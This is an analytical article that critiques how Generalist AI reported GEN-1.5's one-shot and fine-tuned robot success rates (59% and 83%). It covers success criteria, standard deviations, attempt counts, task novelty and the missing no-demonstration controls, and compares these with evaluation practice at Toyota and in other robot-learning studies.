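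By these definitions, the 59% is close to a one-shot score, except that GEN-1.5 apparently received no written description of the task. The 83% is a fine-tuning score, obtained with unusually little data and training. GEN-1.5 has no published few-shot score in GPT-3's sense.

The post states that the 83% came from gradient steps, but it presents the figures alongside GPT-3's one-shot and few-shot scores. A reader who knows the GPT-3 paper could easily assume that both pairs measure the same thing. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, adds to the confusion when it explains the paper's title by saying that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples "via either in-context learning or efficient fine-tuning." The paper's results came entirely from examples and instructions in the context.

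### GPT-3's scores

The GPT-3 averages that Generalist cites and Li repeats, 45% and 65%, also need correcting. Brown and colleagues report almost the same numbers for a single task, in which GPT-3 had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred. The paper also uses this task as its first illustration of in-context learning, which may be why the task's scores were mistaken for overall averages.

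Across about 40 tests in the GPT-3 paper's appendix, the unweighted mean accuracy is roughly 51% with one example and 57% with several. The tests range from trivia to five-digit arithmetic, and Brown and colleagues warn against treating their own aggregate as a rigorous benchmark. Still, the average gain of about 6 points is far below GEN-1.5's 24-point rise from 59% to 83%, which is much closer to GPT-3's result on one artificial word puzzle.

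GPT-3's scores, unlike GEN-1.5's, each come with a result for no examples. On the punctuation puzzle, GPT-3 scored 8.3% with only a description of the task, and a single example raised its score by about 37 points. On analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, it scored 53.7% without an example, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several. The two one-shot scores are only 14 points apart, but the example helped much more on the puzzle than on the analogies. Without a similar baseline, GEN-1.5's 59% could reflect a large gain from the demonstration or a small one.

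RoboICL, a system from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies the few-shot method to robots as GPT-3 used it. It keeps the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra frozen and gives the model a few demonstrations when the robot has to act, according to 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026). It also keeps a running record of the robot's recent actions and how the scene changed. An equivalent test of GEN-1.5 would put two to four demonstrations of the same task in the context window, take no gradient steps, and average the success rate over the ten tasks.

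## The ten tasks, how success was scored and what the averages show

IoT Tech News lists the ten tasks by name without describing them. The names suggest roughly what each one demands and where a judge might hesitate:

| Task | What the robot has to do | A doubtful result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve money from a purse | Pinch a thin banknote and pull it free | The note hangs halfway out |
| Twist the lid off a glass jar | Hold the jar, turn the lid, lift it away | The lid is loose but still on the jar |
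| Fold paper | Bring one edge of the sheet over the other | The fold is crooked or springs open |
| Stack two cups | Set one cup on or in the other | The upper cup topples after release |
| Sweep trash with a brush | Grip a brush and push loose pieces | One piece stays behind |
| Open a book cover | Get under the edge and swing the cover over | The cover falls shut again |
| Brush a cube into a bowl | Grip a brush and push one object to a target | The gripper, not the brush, pushes the cube in |
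| Turn a phone over | Lift a flat object and rotate it | The phone drops the last few centimeters |
| Unzip a pencil pouch | Hold the pouch and pull a small tab | The zipper stops halfway |
| Remove a vacuum pad | Grip the pad and pull it off | One corner stays attached |

Some task names are ambiguous. A "vacuum pad" is probably the cleaning pad of a robot vacuum, since Generalist had earlier used GEN-1 to service such machines, but engineers also use the term for a suction cup. IoT Tech News describes the phone task as flipping the phone "upside down," which could mean turning it face down or end to end.

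The ten tasks cover fewer than ten skills. Two of them use a brush, so a robot that grips a brush badly will do worse at both. The pouch and the purse are both soft containers that shift when the robot pulls on them, and in one of Generalist's videos the robot unzips a pouch and then takes money out of it. The tasks probably also differ in difficulty, since a cup can be perhaps a centimeter off and still nest inside another, while a zipper tab is only a few millimeters wide.

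The text of Generalist's post and the caption of its results figure give only the two averages, and neither IoT Tech News nor Li adds a rate for any single task. A reader therefore can't tell whether the robot was mediocre at every task or, for example, good with cups and poor with zippers.

### When is a zipper open?

Generalist does not define success for any of the ten tasks. It also does not state any time limits, the starting positions, whether second tries counted, or who judged the attempts.

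Suppose the robot tries the pencil pouch 100 times. It opens the zipper fully in 45 attempts, stops halfway in 20 and never moves the tab in 35. Its success rate is 45% if the zipper must be fully open, 55% if a half-open zipper earns half a point, and 65% if a gap wide enough to reach inside is sufficient. On one task, the 20-point gap between the strictest and most lenient rules would move the ten-task average by only 2 points. But every task on the list has some ambiguous outcome like the half-open zipper, and a lenient rule applied to all ten could in principle raise the average by nearly as much as the ten gradient steps did.

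Success rates also depend on when an attempt is judged. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robots that learn by trial and error, counts an attempt as a success if the robot meets the condition at any moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough. Under that rule, a book would count as opened even if its cover fell shut a second later, and cups would count as stacked even if they then toppled. This is a reasonable way to track whether a robot is learning, but it counts some attempts that a person who wanted the cups stacked would consider failures.

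Second tries can have a surprisingly large effect. If the robot succeeds on a single grasp with probability q, and up to m independent grasps fit into one attempt, the success rate is

1 − (1 − q)^m

Generalist says the prompted robot can recover from mistakes, so some of its successes probably came after a failed grasp. Recovery is useful, but it makes the 59% depend partly on how long the operators were willing to wait. For example, a robot that gets a lid off 36% of the time on its first grasp would reach 59% if it had time for a second grasp with the same chance of success.

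Li reports that the objects were in new positions, but not how far they had moved. Starting conditions can also produce successes without the robot's help. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), a study using simulated robots, found that 5 of 200 starting scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the model had meaningfully acted. A robot that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those scenes and checked every remaining success on video. The equivalent at a real table would be a pouch whose zipper starts slightly open. The score also depends on how firmly someone screws the jar lid back on between attempts.

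There is no evidence that Generalist scored its robot generously. If the same judges applied the same rule to the prompted and the trained robot, a lenient rule would have raised both averages, but it could also have changed the gap between them. For example, if the prompted robot stopped halfway more often than the trained one, counting half-open zippers as successes would narrow the gap.

### How the Toyota Research Institute runs its tests

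Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether pretraining on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations helps a robot model learn particular tasks, and published their procedure in detail in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch on one task. The eight real-world tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the center of a table to coring and slicing an apple, then wiping the knife and returning it to its sheath. Each model made 50 attempts at each task under each set of conditions, for 1,800 attempts in total on real robots.

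The operator arranged the objects to match a stored picture, which the software laid over the live camera image. The models then made one attempt each, in random order, and the operator restored the scene after every attempt. The operator did not know which model was controlling the robot. Every model finished its attempt before the operator set up the next arrangement, so any change in the room's light during the afternoon affected all of them.

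The operator also answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. The rules allowed the operator to stop an attempt only if the robot had succeeded, become dangerous, made no progress for a while, or started repeating itself. Separate reviewers checked about 27% of the recorded attempts. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases, and with 6.25% of the answers overall.

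This low rate of disagreement suggests that human error is a minor problem once the success criterion is written down, so careless judging is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Generalist's 24 points. A vague criterion would be a bigger concern, because two careful judges could apply it differently.

The Toyota results also show how much a time limit can affect the success rate. The robot turned a mug right side up more often on a real table than in simulation, where every attempt ended at a fixed time. When the researchers cut off the real attempts at the simulator's limit, the success rate fell to about the level seen in simulation.

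For this reason, Barreiros and colleagues put more weight on differences between models than on absolute success rates, which they say "can easily be shifted up or down" by changing the difficulty. They tried to design tasks with a success rate of around 50% but often ended up well above or below it. By their standard, we can learn little from the 59% without a comparison under identical conditions, such as the same robot without a demonstration. The rise from 59% to 83% is the right kind of comparison, although the two conditions also differed in the amount of data.

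In a follow-up from the same institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested 89 models in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. They used a finer score as the main measure in the real tests, the share of milestones the robot reached. In pick-and-place tasks, the milestones were coming within 10 cm of the object, grasping it, bringing it within 10 cm of the destination and placing it correctly. Each model made 45 attempts in each of three pick-and-place settings and 30 at each longer task. Reviewers who did not know which model they were watching checked 895 of the attempts and found a discrepancy of 2.01%.

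A milestone score is more informative than a pass-or-fail result, but it can be much higher than the success rate for the same attempts. Packing a drawstring bag, one of the longer tasks, has 14 milestones. A robot that does everything except grasp the strings and pull the bag closed scores 86% on milestones but has a success rate of zero. Generalist's term "success" suggests that each attempt was scored as a pass or a fail, but Generalist doesn't define the term, so the results may include partial credit.

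Like Generalist, many robotics researchers leave out these details. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites earlier work that found inadequate reporting of the number of trials, the starting conditions and the success criteria. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), describes a recommended protocol in which researchers write the criteria before the test, have someone who didn't write them do the scoring, and report counts instead of percentages. Counts matter because 590 successes in 1,000 attempts give a much more certain estimate than 59 in 100, though both are 59%.

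Generalist AI was more forthcoming about its earlier models. It used blind comparisons for GEN-0 and published videos of GEN-1 robots repeating tasks "hundreds of times in a row for hours." A judge could score GEN-1.5 blind quite easily, since a video of the robot working on a jar need not show whether the model had received a prompt or ten gradient steps.

### What the ±10 and ±9 points mean

A standard deviation measures how far numbers typically lie from their average. Generalist reports standard deviations of 10 points for the 59% result and 9 points for the 83% result, but doesn't say which numbers it used to calculate them.

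Generalist most likely calculated a success rate for each task and took the standard deviation of the ten rates. That fits its description of the experiments as "across 10 diverse tasks." The reported standard deviation can't be for individual attempts, because if each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 59% succeed, the standard deviation is √(0.59 × 0.41), or 49 points.

Alternatively, the team may have run the whole test several times, perhaps with different demonstrations, and measured how much the average varied between runs. A variation of 10 points would not be unusual. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes the team behind AutoEval, an automated robot-testing system, as calling ±10% "the natural variance of robot evaluations."

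The distinction affects how much success could have varied between tasks. In any set of ten numbers, none can lie more than about three standard deviations from the average. If the 10 points describe the differences between tasks, then with one demonstration no task fell much below 30% or rose much above 89%, so the robot sometimes succeeded at every task but mastered none. After ten gradient steps, the lowest possible rate for any task is about 56%. If the 10 points instead describe repeated runs, these limits don't apply, and the robot could, for example, have opened the book every time and never moved the zipper.

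Generalist does not say whether its figures describe variation across tasks, though most of the calculations below assume that they do. By contrast, *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory in robot models, explains that the spread in its plots reflects uncertainty due to the number of attempts, "not variation across tasks."

### How much chance could move the averages

Generalist gives no margin of error for its averages, so the intervals below are calculated from the two averages, the two standard deviations and the number of tasks.

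Imagine that Generalist had drawn its ten tasks at random from a large pool of similar ones. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary between draws:

SE = s / √10

where s is the standard deviation of the ten success rates. For the prompted robot, that is 10 / √10, or about 3.2 points. A 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true average in 95% of such draws, extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction when there are only ten values. The results are:

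| Condition | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, no training | 59% | 3.2 points | about 52% to 66% |
| Ten gradient steps | 83% | 2.8 points | about 77% to 89% |

This method doesn't require the number of attempts the robot made at each task. With very few attempts, luck would have scattered the ten rates more widely, increasing s and widening the interval.

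The two intervals are far apart, but Generalist apparently used the same ten tasks in both conditions, so the gap should be judged by how much each task improved. Generalist does not publish these improvements, and their standard deviation depends on whether the tasks that went well with a prompt also went well after training. If the two sets of success rates were unrelated, a 95% interval for the average improvement would run from about 14 to 34 points. In the worst case, where the best tasks under one condition were exactly the worst under the other, it would run from about 10 to 38 points. Both intervals are well above zero, so chance variation across tasks is a poor explanation for the gap.

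A difference this large also doesn't take many attempts to detect. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent attempts per model at the usual statistical thresholds. The same kind of calculation for 59% and 83% gives about 55 attempts per condition, or five or six per task. The difference Generalist reports is therefore fairly unlikely to be due to chance, but a claim that a new version of GEN-1.5 had improved from 59% to 65% would need much more testing.

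These intervals cover only random variation. If Generalist tested the prompted robot in one week and the trained robot in another, a shifted camera or a worn gripper could have affected only one condition. Toyota's method of alternating the models would remove that error, but running more attempts would not. *Physical AI* also warns that attempts may be correlated when they share a setup or an operator, so 50 attempts in one afternoon may provide less information than 50 independent ones.

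The choice of demonstration is a further source of variation, and it applies only to prompting. One recording of the pouch might lead to success 75% of the time and another only 40%, perhaps because the person's hand blocked the camera. For a given task, the success rate that a new user should expect is an average over possible recordings,

S = Σ P(d) S(d)

where P(d) is the probability that the user makes recording d, and S(d) is the success rate with that recording in the context window. If Generalist used one recording per task, even a thousand attempts would measure S(d) for that recording alone. When the team picks recordings at random, some are lucky and some unlucky, and the interval from 52% to 66% already allows for this because the luck adds to the spread between tasks. It doesn't allow for trying several recordings and keeping the best, which would raise all ten rates. Generalist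 doesn't say how it chose the recordings.

Barreiros and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their intervals apply to the particular models they trained, and retraining on the same data with different random choices would produce slightly different models. The same is true of the ten versions of GEN-1.5 that produced the 83% success rate.

### Clues to the number of attempts

If each attempt simply passed or failed and the robot made the same number of attempts at every task, a 59% average means it tried each task at least seven times. With six attempts per task, or 60 in all, 35 successes give 58.3% and 36 give 60%, so no result rounds to 59%. The same is true of any smaller number per task. With seven, 41 successes in 70 attempts give 58.6%, which rounds to 59%.

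The standard deviations offer another clue. Even if all ten tasks were equally difficult, their measured success rates would differ by luck. With n attempts per task and a true success rate of p, the standard deviation due to chance alone is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Any real differences between the tasks add to this. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so subtracting the chance variance from the reported variance gives a rough estimate of the real differences:

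| Attempts per task | Chance spread at 59% | Real spread left over | Chance spread at 83% | Real spread left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | none | 12 points | none |
| 25 | 10 points | 2 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 7 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 9 points | 4 points | 8 points |

With ten attempts per task, chance alone would typically spread the prompted robot's success rates across tasks by about 16 percentage points, but Generalist reports a spread of 10. A spread that small would occur slightly less than one time in ten, and the trained robot's 9-point spread about one time in five. Both together would be rare, and real differences between tasks would make them rarer still. This suggests that the robot made more than ten attempts per task.

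With 25 attempts per task, chance alone would explain almost all of the 10 points, and a jar lid, a zipper and a book cover would have been about equally difficult for the robot. That seems doubtful, because researchers at Toyota aimed for similar success rates and still got very different ones. Fifty or more attempts per task would leave room for moderate differences. The one-step test also hints at a higher count, since it probably involved at least 155 attempts at a single task. If the robot tried each of the ten tasks that often, chance would account for only about 4 of the 10 points.

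None of this settles how many attempts each task got, because a standard deviation calculated from ten values is imprecise. A measured spread of 10 points is compatible with a true spread of about 7 to 18 points, which includes the 16 points expected from ten attempts per task. Partial credit would also reduce the spread, since a half-open zipper would score 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. A fixed set of starting positions would reduce it too. If the robot always succeeds from six positions and always fails from four others, ten attempts, one from each position, give exactly 60% every time.

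The number of attempts matters most when judging a single task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, lists the 95% interval for every possible result in ten trials. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 31% to 83%, and even ten out of ten only shows that the rate is probably above 72%. The simulated benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) also uses ten attempts per task and treats single-task results as coarse indicators. It recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about one task, which narrows the interval to about 10 points either way. Toyota's 50 attempts give about 14 points either way at a success rate of 59%. If Generalist published a success rate for the jar without the number of attempts, readers could not judge how precise it was.

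### Ten tasks are not a sample of housework

The interval from 52% to 66% applies to the pool of tasks from which Generalist might have drawn its ten, and nobody has defined that pool. At best, it is something like the short tabletop tasks a robotics company would choose to test two simple grippers. The ten tasks include no pouring, cutting or laundry, nothing heavy, and nothing that takes several minutes. Adding ten tasks at which the prompted robot succeeded 20% of the time would lower the average to about 40%, well below the interval.

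The overlap between tasks is a much smaller problem. If the two brush tasks were alike enough to count as one, the test would contain slightly fewer than nine independent tasks, and the interval would widen only to about 51% to 67%.

How Generalist selected the tasks matters more. The company doesn't explain its choice or say whether it tried other tasks first. Dropping tasks at which the robot nearly always failed would raise the average and make the remaining success rates more alike. Selection could therefore explain the surprisingly small spread, but so could a large number of attempts at moderately difficult tasks. There is no direct evidence of selection, and a company with a good sense of what its robot can do could easily choose tasks that suit it without hiding any failures.

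An estimate for a household would also need to take into account how often each task comes up:

H = Σ wⱼ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the success rate on task j and wⱼ is that task's share of all the tasks people want done. Generalist's average gives every task a weight of one tenth. Few homes need a robot to turn over a phone as often as to put away dishes, which is not on the list. To estimate H, an outside group could write a long list of household tasks, draw some at random before anyone had tried them on the robot, and report every result, including the zeros.

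The same reasoning applies within a task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on the number of different objects tested, not the number of attempts. A thousand attempts at one glass jar would give a precise success rate for that jar but little information about the next one, whose lid may be wider, smoother or tighter. Generalist reports that the version trained on jars could also twist the lids off cups and bottles it had never seen, but gives no success rate for them. It also does not say how many different jars, pouches or books it used in the ten-task test.

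## Whether the tasks were new to the model

Generalist describes GEN-1.5 as able to learn a new task in seconds. How much that means depends on what was new about the ten tasks. Opening a glass jar could be new to the model in four ways:

| What is new | What the model had met before the test |
|---|---|
| The recording | Many jar openings, but not the one in the prompt |
| The objects | People opening jars, but no jar with this shape or lid |
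| The task | Jars, and people turning doorknobs, but nobody unscrewing a lid |
| The kind of motion | Nothing that involves gripping an object and turning it |

If the motion is new, the model has to learn a motor skill from a few seconds of data, but if only the recording is new, the prompt just selects something that appeared many times in training. None of the ten tasks seems to need a new kind of motion, because people routinely pull, twist, fold and sweep in the homes, warehouses and factories that supplied the pretraining data. It is harder to tell whether the objects or the tasks were new.

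Huang and colleagues argue in their survey that researchers who call a task new should specify which relation the model has not seen, such as a lid coming off when it turns, and which motor skills the model already had. A task that is missing from the list of training tasks can still be mostly familiar to the model.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues grade tasks by novelty in a simulated benchmark, described in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*. The models trained on 18 tasks and then tried 23 others without a demonstration of any of them. Thirteen of the test tasks shared an object or a motion with the training tasks, and ten shared neither. The team's best model succeeded 37.6% of the time on the first group and 20.3% on the second. π0, an earlier robot model, succeeded 21.7% and 12.0% of the time.

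π0 succeeded 97.3% of the time on one of the ten unfamiliar tasks, which involved a USB stick, but averaged only 2.5% on the other nine. The USB task therefore accounts for most of π0's 12.0% average. It also shows that a model can be nearly perfect at a task missing from its training list, even without a demonstration.

### From one demonstration to learning

The case that GEN-1.5 learned its ten tasks from the demonstrations goes like this:

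1. Generalist did not train the model on the ten tasks.
2. The robot succeeds at these tasks after one demonstration of each.
3. If a robot succeeds at a task it never trained on, after one demonstration, it must have learned the task from the demonstration.

Conclusion: GEN-1.5 learned the ten tasks from the demonstrations.

It is unclear what the pretraining data contained and whether the robot needed the demonstrations, though there is little reason to doubt that it often succeeds after one demonstration.

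### What the pretraining data contained

Generalist writes that the tasks "were not engineered into the pretraining data beforehand." By this account, nobody added jar openings to the data to help the model pass the test, but the data could still have contained some. The company adds that it prompted the model "without regard to the pretraining data distribution," which suggests that the team chose the tasks without checking how common they were in the data.

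Others have made the claim stronger. Radical Ventures, an investor in the company, writes that GEN-1.5 can complete "novel tasks not contained within its training data." Li's article describes the ten tasks as "new," while Generalist calls them "diverse" in its own description of the experiment.

It would be surprising if these tasks were completely absent from the training data. GEN-1 had more than half a million hours of data, and GEN-1.5 probably had at least as much. If people spent one millionth of that time twisting lids off jars, the data would contain half an hour of lid twisting, or about 300 openings at six seconds each. Zippers, book covers and cups are at least as common in homes as jars.

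Some of Generalist's wording suggests the tasks were new to the model. Its measurement of weight changes used "held out" tasks, which may be the same ten. But holding out jar opening, for example, could mean excluding every recording of anyone opening a jar from pretraining, or excluding only the recordings made for the test. Only the broader exclusion would make the task new, and it would be difficult with data from ordinary homes, where someone may open a jar while cooking dinner.

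A language search could help show whether the tasks were new to the model. Generalist ran one over 1,891,392 scenes to find the pretraining examples closest to one task, brushing a block into a bowl. Such a search usually turns the query and a written description of each scene into lists of numbers, then returns the scenes whose numbers are closest to the query's. The post shows the scenes it found and describes them as only approximately the closest. The post doesn't include a similar search for jar lids, zippers or purses.

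A language search could show that a task was familiar, for example by returning 300 jar openings, but it couldn't reliably show that a task was new. The descriptions might leave out jar openings, since someone who labels a scene "making pasta" may not mention the jar of sauce. The search also compares words, so it could miss a similar movement made with a different object. Even so, running it for all ten tasks and publishing the closest matches would take little work, and readers could then judge the novelty of each task separately.

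### The banana and the dustpan

The company did that search to support its most striking example of improvisation. It fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl, then gave the robot other tools. When given a banana, the robot used it like a brush to sweep the block. According to Li, it laid the banana sideways against the table and pushed the block along bit by bit. When given a dustpan, the robot instead got the block onto it, lifted it and tipped the block into the bowl. Li says the robot used its other hand to push the block onto the dustpan.

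The banana is a new object used in a familiar motion, but the dustpan also requires lifting and tipping, which aren't part of sweeping. Generalist writes that the fine-tuning data contained no dustpan used this way, that to the best of its knowledge the pretraining data didn't either, and that the nearest pretraining examples bear little resemblance to the task. The dustpan is therefore the best evidence in the post that the model can go beyond what it has seen. However, people often tip things out of pans, trays and boxes, and a search for block-sweeping scenes might miss those examples. Generalist doesn't report how often either tool worked.

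These results came from a fine-tuned model, so they are not part of the one-shot test. The robot also improvised its uses of a banana and a dustpan, which nobody had shown it. If anything, the results make it harder to credit the demonstrations for the 59% success rate, because they suggest that the model can generate ways of using the objects in front of it without being shown.

Generalist also reports that models fine-tuned to put one block into one bowl sometimes went on to sort several blocks by color. After a single gradient step on the same kind of data, a robot removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl, put the block in, and sometimes put the paper back. Since these models tidied up without being asked, a model might also open a jar unasked.

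### What the robot would do with no demonstration

A no-prompt control tests this directly. The team would put the same jar in front of the same robot, leave the context window without a demonstration, and count how often the lid came off. To see what the result could reveal, split the success rate into two factors:

S = g × e

where g is the share of attempts in which the robot goes for the intended task, and e is the share of those attempts that it completes. Suppose a closed jar is the only object on the table. Without a prompt, the robot tries the lid in 90% of attempts and gets it off in 65% of those. Its success rate is 58.5%, practically the same as Generalist's average, and the demonstration has contributed nothing.

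Now suppose the unprompted robot tries the lid only 20% of the time and a demonstration raises that to 90%. Success rises from 13% to 58.5% because the demonstration identified the task, but the robot is no better at twisting lids than before. Only a rise in e would show that the robot learned how to do the task from the recording.

Generalist reports no such control. The team was surprised to see "any measurable competence" in the one-shot results, which is weak evidence that the unprompted robot did badly, since they would hardly have been surprised if it had already been opening jars on its own. In a company video, the robot is prompted to unzip a pouch and then to take money out of it. It seems to follow the prompts, but it might have done the same without them, because opening the pouch and then taking the money is the obvious order. A demonstration of closing the zipper again would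 have been a better test, because a robot that ignored it would probably reach for the money.

Results from another robot system show how much the missing control could matter. Li, Han and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple*) compared their SimpleICL system, which takes a video demonstration as its prompt, with a version that had no video input. On seven simulated tasks absent from the training data, average success was 66% with the video and 26% without it. On a different test, built from combinations of tasks in the simulator's standard set, it was 72% with the video and 62% without.

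The demonstration therefore raised the success rate by 40 points in one test and 10 in the other, although the success rates with a demonstration were similar. If removing the demonstration reduced GEN-1.5's 59% in the same proportions, it would drop to about 23% or 51%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but Generalist has published nothing that rules out either.

SimpleICL's control differs slightly from the one needed for GEN-1.5, because the version without video apparently still had a written instruction and so had some idea of the task. It scored almost the same on the new tasks as Fast-WAM, a model that works from written instructions and averaged 25%. The benefit of the video also varied a lot between tasks. Adding the video raised success from 8% to 58% at touching a toy car, but only from 47% to 63% at putting cards on a plate. The benefit of a demonstration probably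 varies in the same way across GEN-1.5's ten tasks. There is one obvious thing to do with a jar or a zipper, but a robot that sees a cube, a brush and a bowl could reasonably ignore the brush and pick up the cube.

The SimpleICL team also tested a real robot arm on eight new tasks in three kinds of scene. The other two models in the comparison did not get the video:

| Scene | SimpleICL | Fast-WAM | π0.5 |
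|---|---|---|---|
| Only one possible task, with one way to do it | 81% | 80% | 72% |
| Several possible tasks | 70% | 65% | 47% |
| Several valid ways to do the task | 68% | 42% | 31% |

In the simplest scenes, Fast-WAM did about as well without a demonstration as SimpleICL did with one, even though many of the objects were new. The demonstration clearly helped only when the scene left a choice, such as which of two neighboring plates to wipe. Generalist doesn't say what else was on the table in its ten-task test. If each scene held only the objects for one task, the 59% success rate was measured in conditions where a demonstration may add very little.

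### Which parts of a demonstration to follow

Li and colleagues call the underlying difficulty prompt ambiguity. A video shows details such as a path through space, a particular mug, a way of holding it and a final result, but it doesn't show which of them matter. Similarly, a video of someone opening a jar left-handed doesn't show whether the task requires the left hand.

The team decided in advance that the robot should follow the type of action, the identity of the object, the order of the steps and how the person grips the object. The robot should ignore the object's exact position, the person's speed and style, and the background. The team then built its training data to match these rules. For example, some pairs of recordings show a person and a robot both gripping a mug by the handle, and other pairs show them both gripping the same mug by the body.

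Without this kind of data, the robot still followed the demonstrated order of steps about as well as with it. But it used the demonstrated grip only 49% of the time on average, compared with 82% when the training data included different grips for the same object. Each test object had two possible grips, so 49% is about what random choice would give.

The team found a similar problem with positions. When the training pairs always showed the person and the robot in nearly identical layouts, moving the target object cut success from 80% to 51%, because the robot went to the place shown in the video. When the pairs mixed layouts, success fell only from 81% to 79%.

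GEN-1.5 had no comparable rules, since Generalist says it never trained the model to use demonstrations. The model must have learned something about which parts of a demonstration to follow, because it attempted the tasks with objects in new positions. Nobody has reported whether it also follows the finer details. Generalist's fine-tuned models sometimes depart from them, brushing with either hand when the demonstrations used only one, or turning a lid with two hands after training on one-handed examples. The company presents this as useful flexibility, which it is for opening a jar, but it would be a failure in a task where the grip matters, and scoring only whether the lid came off would miss it.

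### Controls for a repeat of the test

Besides measuring success without a demonstration, Huang and colleagues recommend showing the robot a demonstration of a different task it could do in the same scene. With two cups on the table, for example, one demonstration might put the red cup into the blue one and another the blue cup into the red one. A robot that uses the demonstration should change the order to match. If it instead stacks the cups in the same order every time, testing only that order would make it look as if it had learned perfectly from the demonstration.

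This is a known problem with written instructions. The survey describes LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks on which models can score highly when given only a task number, because they can identify the task from the scene. In a later version, LIBERO-CF, researchers kept the familiar scenes but asked for a different task that was equally possible. The models often did the task they associated with the scene instead.

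In the survey's other controls, the team would replace the object the robot handles, then the one that receives it, then both, and run each condition with the right demonstration, a different one and none. In the brushing task, a sponge could replace the cube and a box could replace the bowl. Huang and colleagues also recommend scoring the robot's choice of task separately from its physical success, which would give separate values for g and e.

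A no-prompt control needs only robot time, with no new recordings or training. The closer unprompted success is to the 59% achieved with one demonstration, the more attempts are needed to detect a difference. If unprompted success were 23%, about 25 attempts with a demonstration and 25 without would usually be enough. If it were 51%, the team would need about 600 of each.

These comparisons would show whether the robot uses the demonstration, but not whether the task was new. A model could have been trained on thousands of examples of people stacking cups and still need a prompt to determine which cup goes on top. Huang and colleagues make the same point about undisclosed pretraining data, which leaves it uncertain whether a task is new even after a test shows that the robot depends on its prompt.

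### Distance from the training data

Nvidia researcher Jim Fan has raised the most prominent doubt about what one-shot results mean. Skild AI quotes his general argument that a model with enough data needs no examples for many behaviors. It can pick up an unfamiliar object without fine-tuning because it "just knows" what to do in a scene similar to its training data. Fan says that whether in-context learning truly works also "depends on how far away the test is from training."

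Li reports that Fan is cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5 and applied the same caveat to it. Li explains that if the zippers, jars and wallets in the test closely resemble ones the model was trained on, doing a task after one demonstration is different from learning an unfamiliar task. Nvidia invested in Generalist in June 2026, so Fan had no obvious motive to play down the result.

Skild AI goes further and writes that other recent work, including GEN-1.5, largely covers tasks that are short or already present in the pretraining data. This adds little to Fan's argument, because Skild AI sells a competing model and has given no evidence about what is in Generalist's data. Its statement would also be true if the tasks were short but new to the model, and Generalist acknowledges that they are short.

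Skild AI's own experiments are more useful because they measure the effect of distance from the training data. In one, the company took a task with narrow training data and tested it in five stages, each further from that data. The objects started in their usual places, then shifted by 15 cm, then by 30 cm. The fourth stage used different objects with the same function, and the fifth used a layout that forced the robot to do half the actions with its other arm. At the fifth stage, a policy that followed written instructions lost up to three times as much of its performance as one that followed a demonstration.

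The gap was even wider on tasks outside the training data, where S1 completed 66% of the steps and the instruction-following policy completed 9%. On familiar tasks, the demonstration gave only a moderate advantage. SimpleICL's results show the same pattern. A robot does well on tasks close to its training data and barely needs the demonstration, but as tasks get less familiar, they become harder and the demonstration matters more. GEN-1.5's 59% average covers ten tasks of unknown familiarity, so it could come from familiar tasks, unfamiliar ones, or a mixture of both.

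Generalist could find out by testing the model on progressively less familiar objects, from a jar to a latch built for the experiment that opens only after the robot slides, turns and then lifts it. Each movement would be familiar, but no home or factory recording could contain that sequence with that object. If the model opened the latch after one demonstration but failed without one, that would be much stronger evidence of learning than success with any number of jars.

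### "Something it nearly knows"

Generalist's account is closer to Fan's than the phrase "learn a new task" suggests. Near the end of its post, the company writes that adapting the model with a few seconds of data, or with one gradient step, is like "reminding the model of something it nearly knows." On this view, the model gets the skill from pretraining and the demonstration prompts the model to use it, which fits how little the weights changed during fine-tuning.

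If the demonstration only reminds the model of a skill it nearly has, the claim of novelty becomes more modest. A model that can nearly open a jar has probably been trained on many jars, or on many things that open in a similar way. The company would still need the no-prompt control to show that the demonstration works as a reminder, because a reminder has to change what the robot does.

If the control came out well and the demonstrations do work as reminders, a robot with a thousand usable skills would still need to find out which one a person wants. In principle that takes very little information, since ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one item among 1,024. A short sentence could often identify the skill, so demonstrations would be worth the trouble mainly for tasks that are easier to show than to describe, such as seating Lego bricks.

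In a packing example from Huang and colleagues, two orders may use the same parts and grasps but need a different sequence. The robot can already make every movement, and a worker could show it the new sequence in seconds instead of calling an engineer. If the robot followed the sequence reliably, a demonstration that only reminded it of movements it already knew would give the factory most of what it wants from learning in this case.

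The survey separates this kind of use from teaching a robot an unfamiliar rule, which appears to be much harder. In one experiment it describes, a robot system had to work out for itself what a set of arbitrarily named commands did, and it succeeded in one of 20 attempts. GEN-1.5's ten tasks include nothing like this. Most people already know how to use a zipper, for example, so a robot can succeed at a zipper task using only what its pretraining could have supplied.

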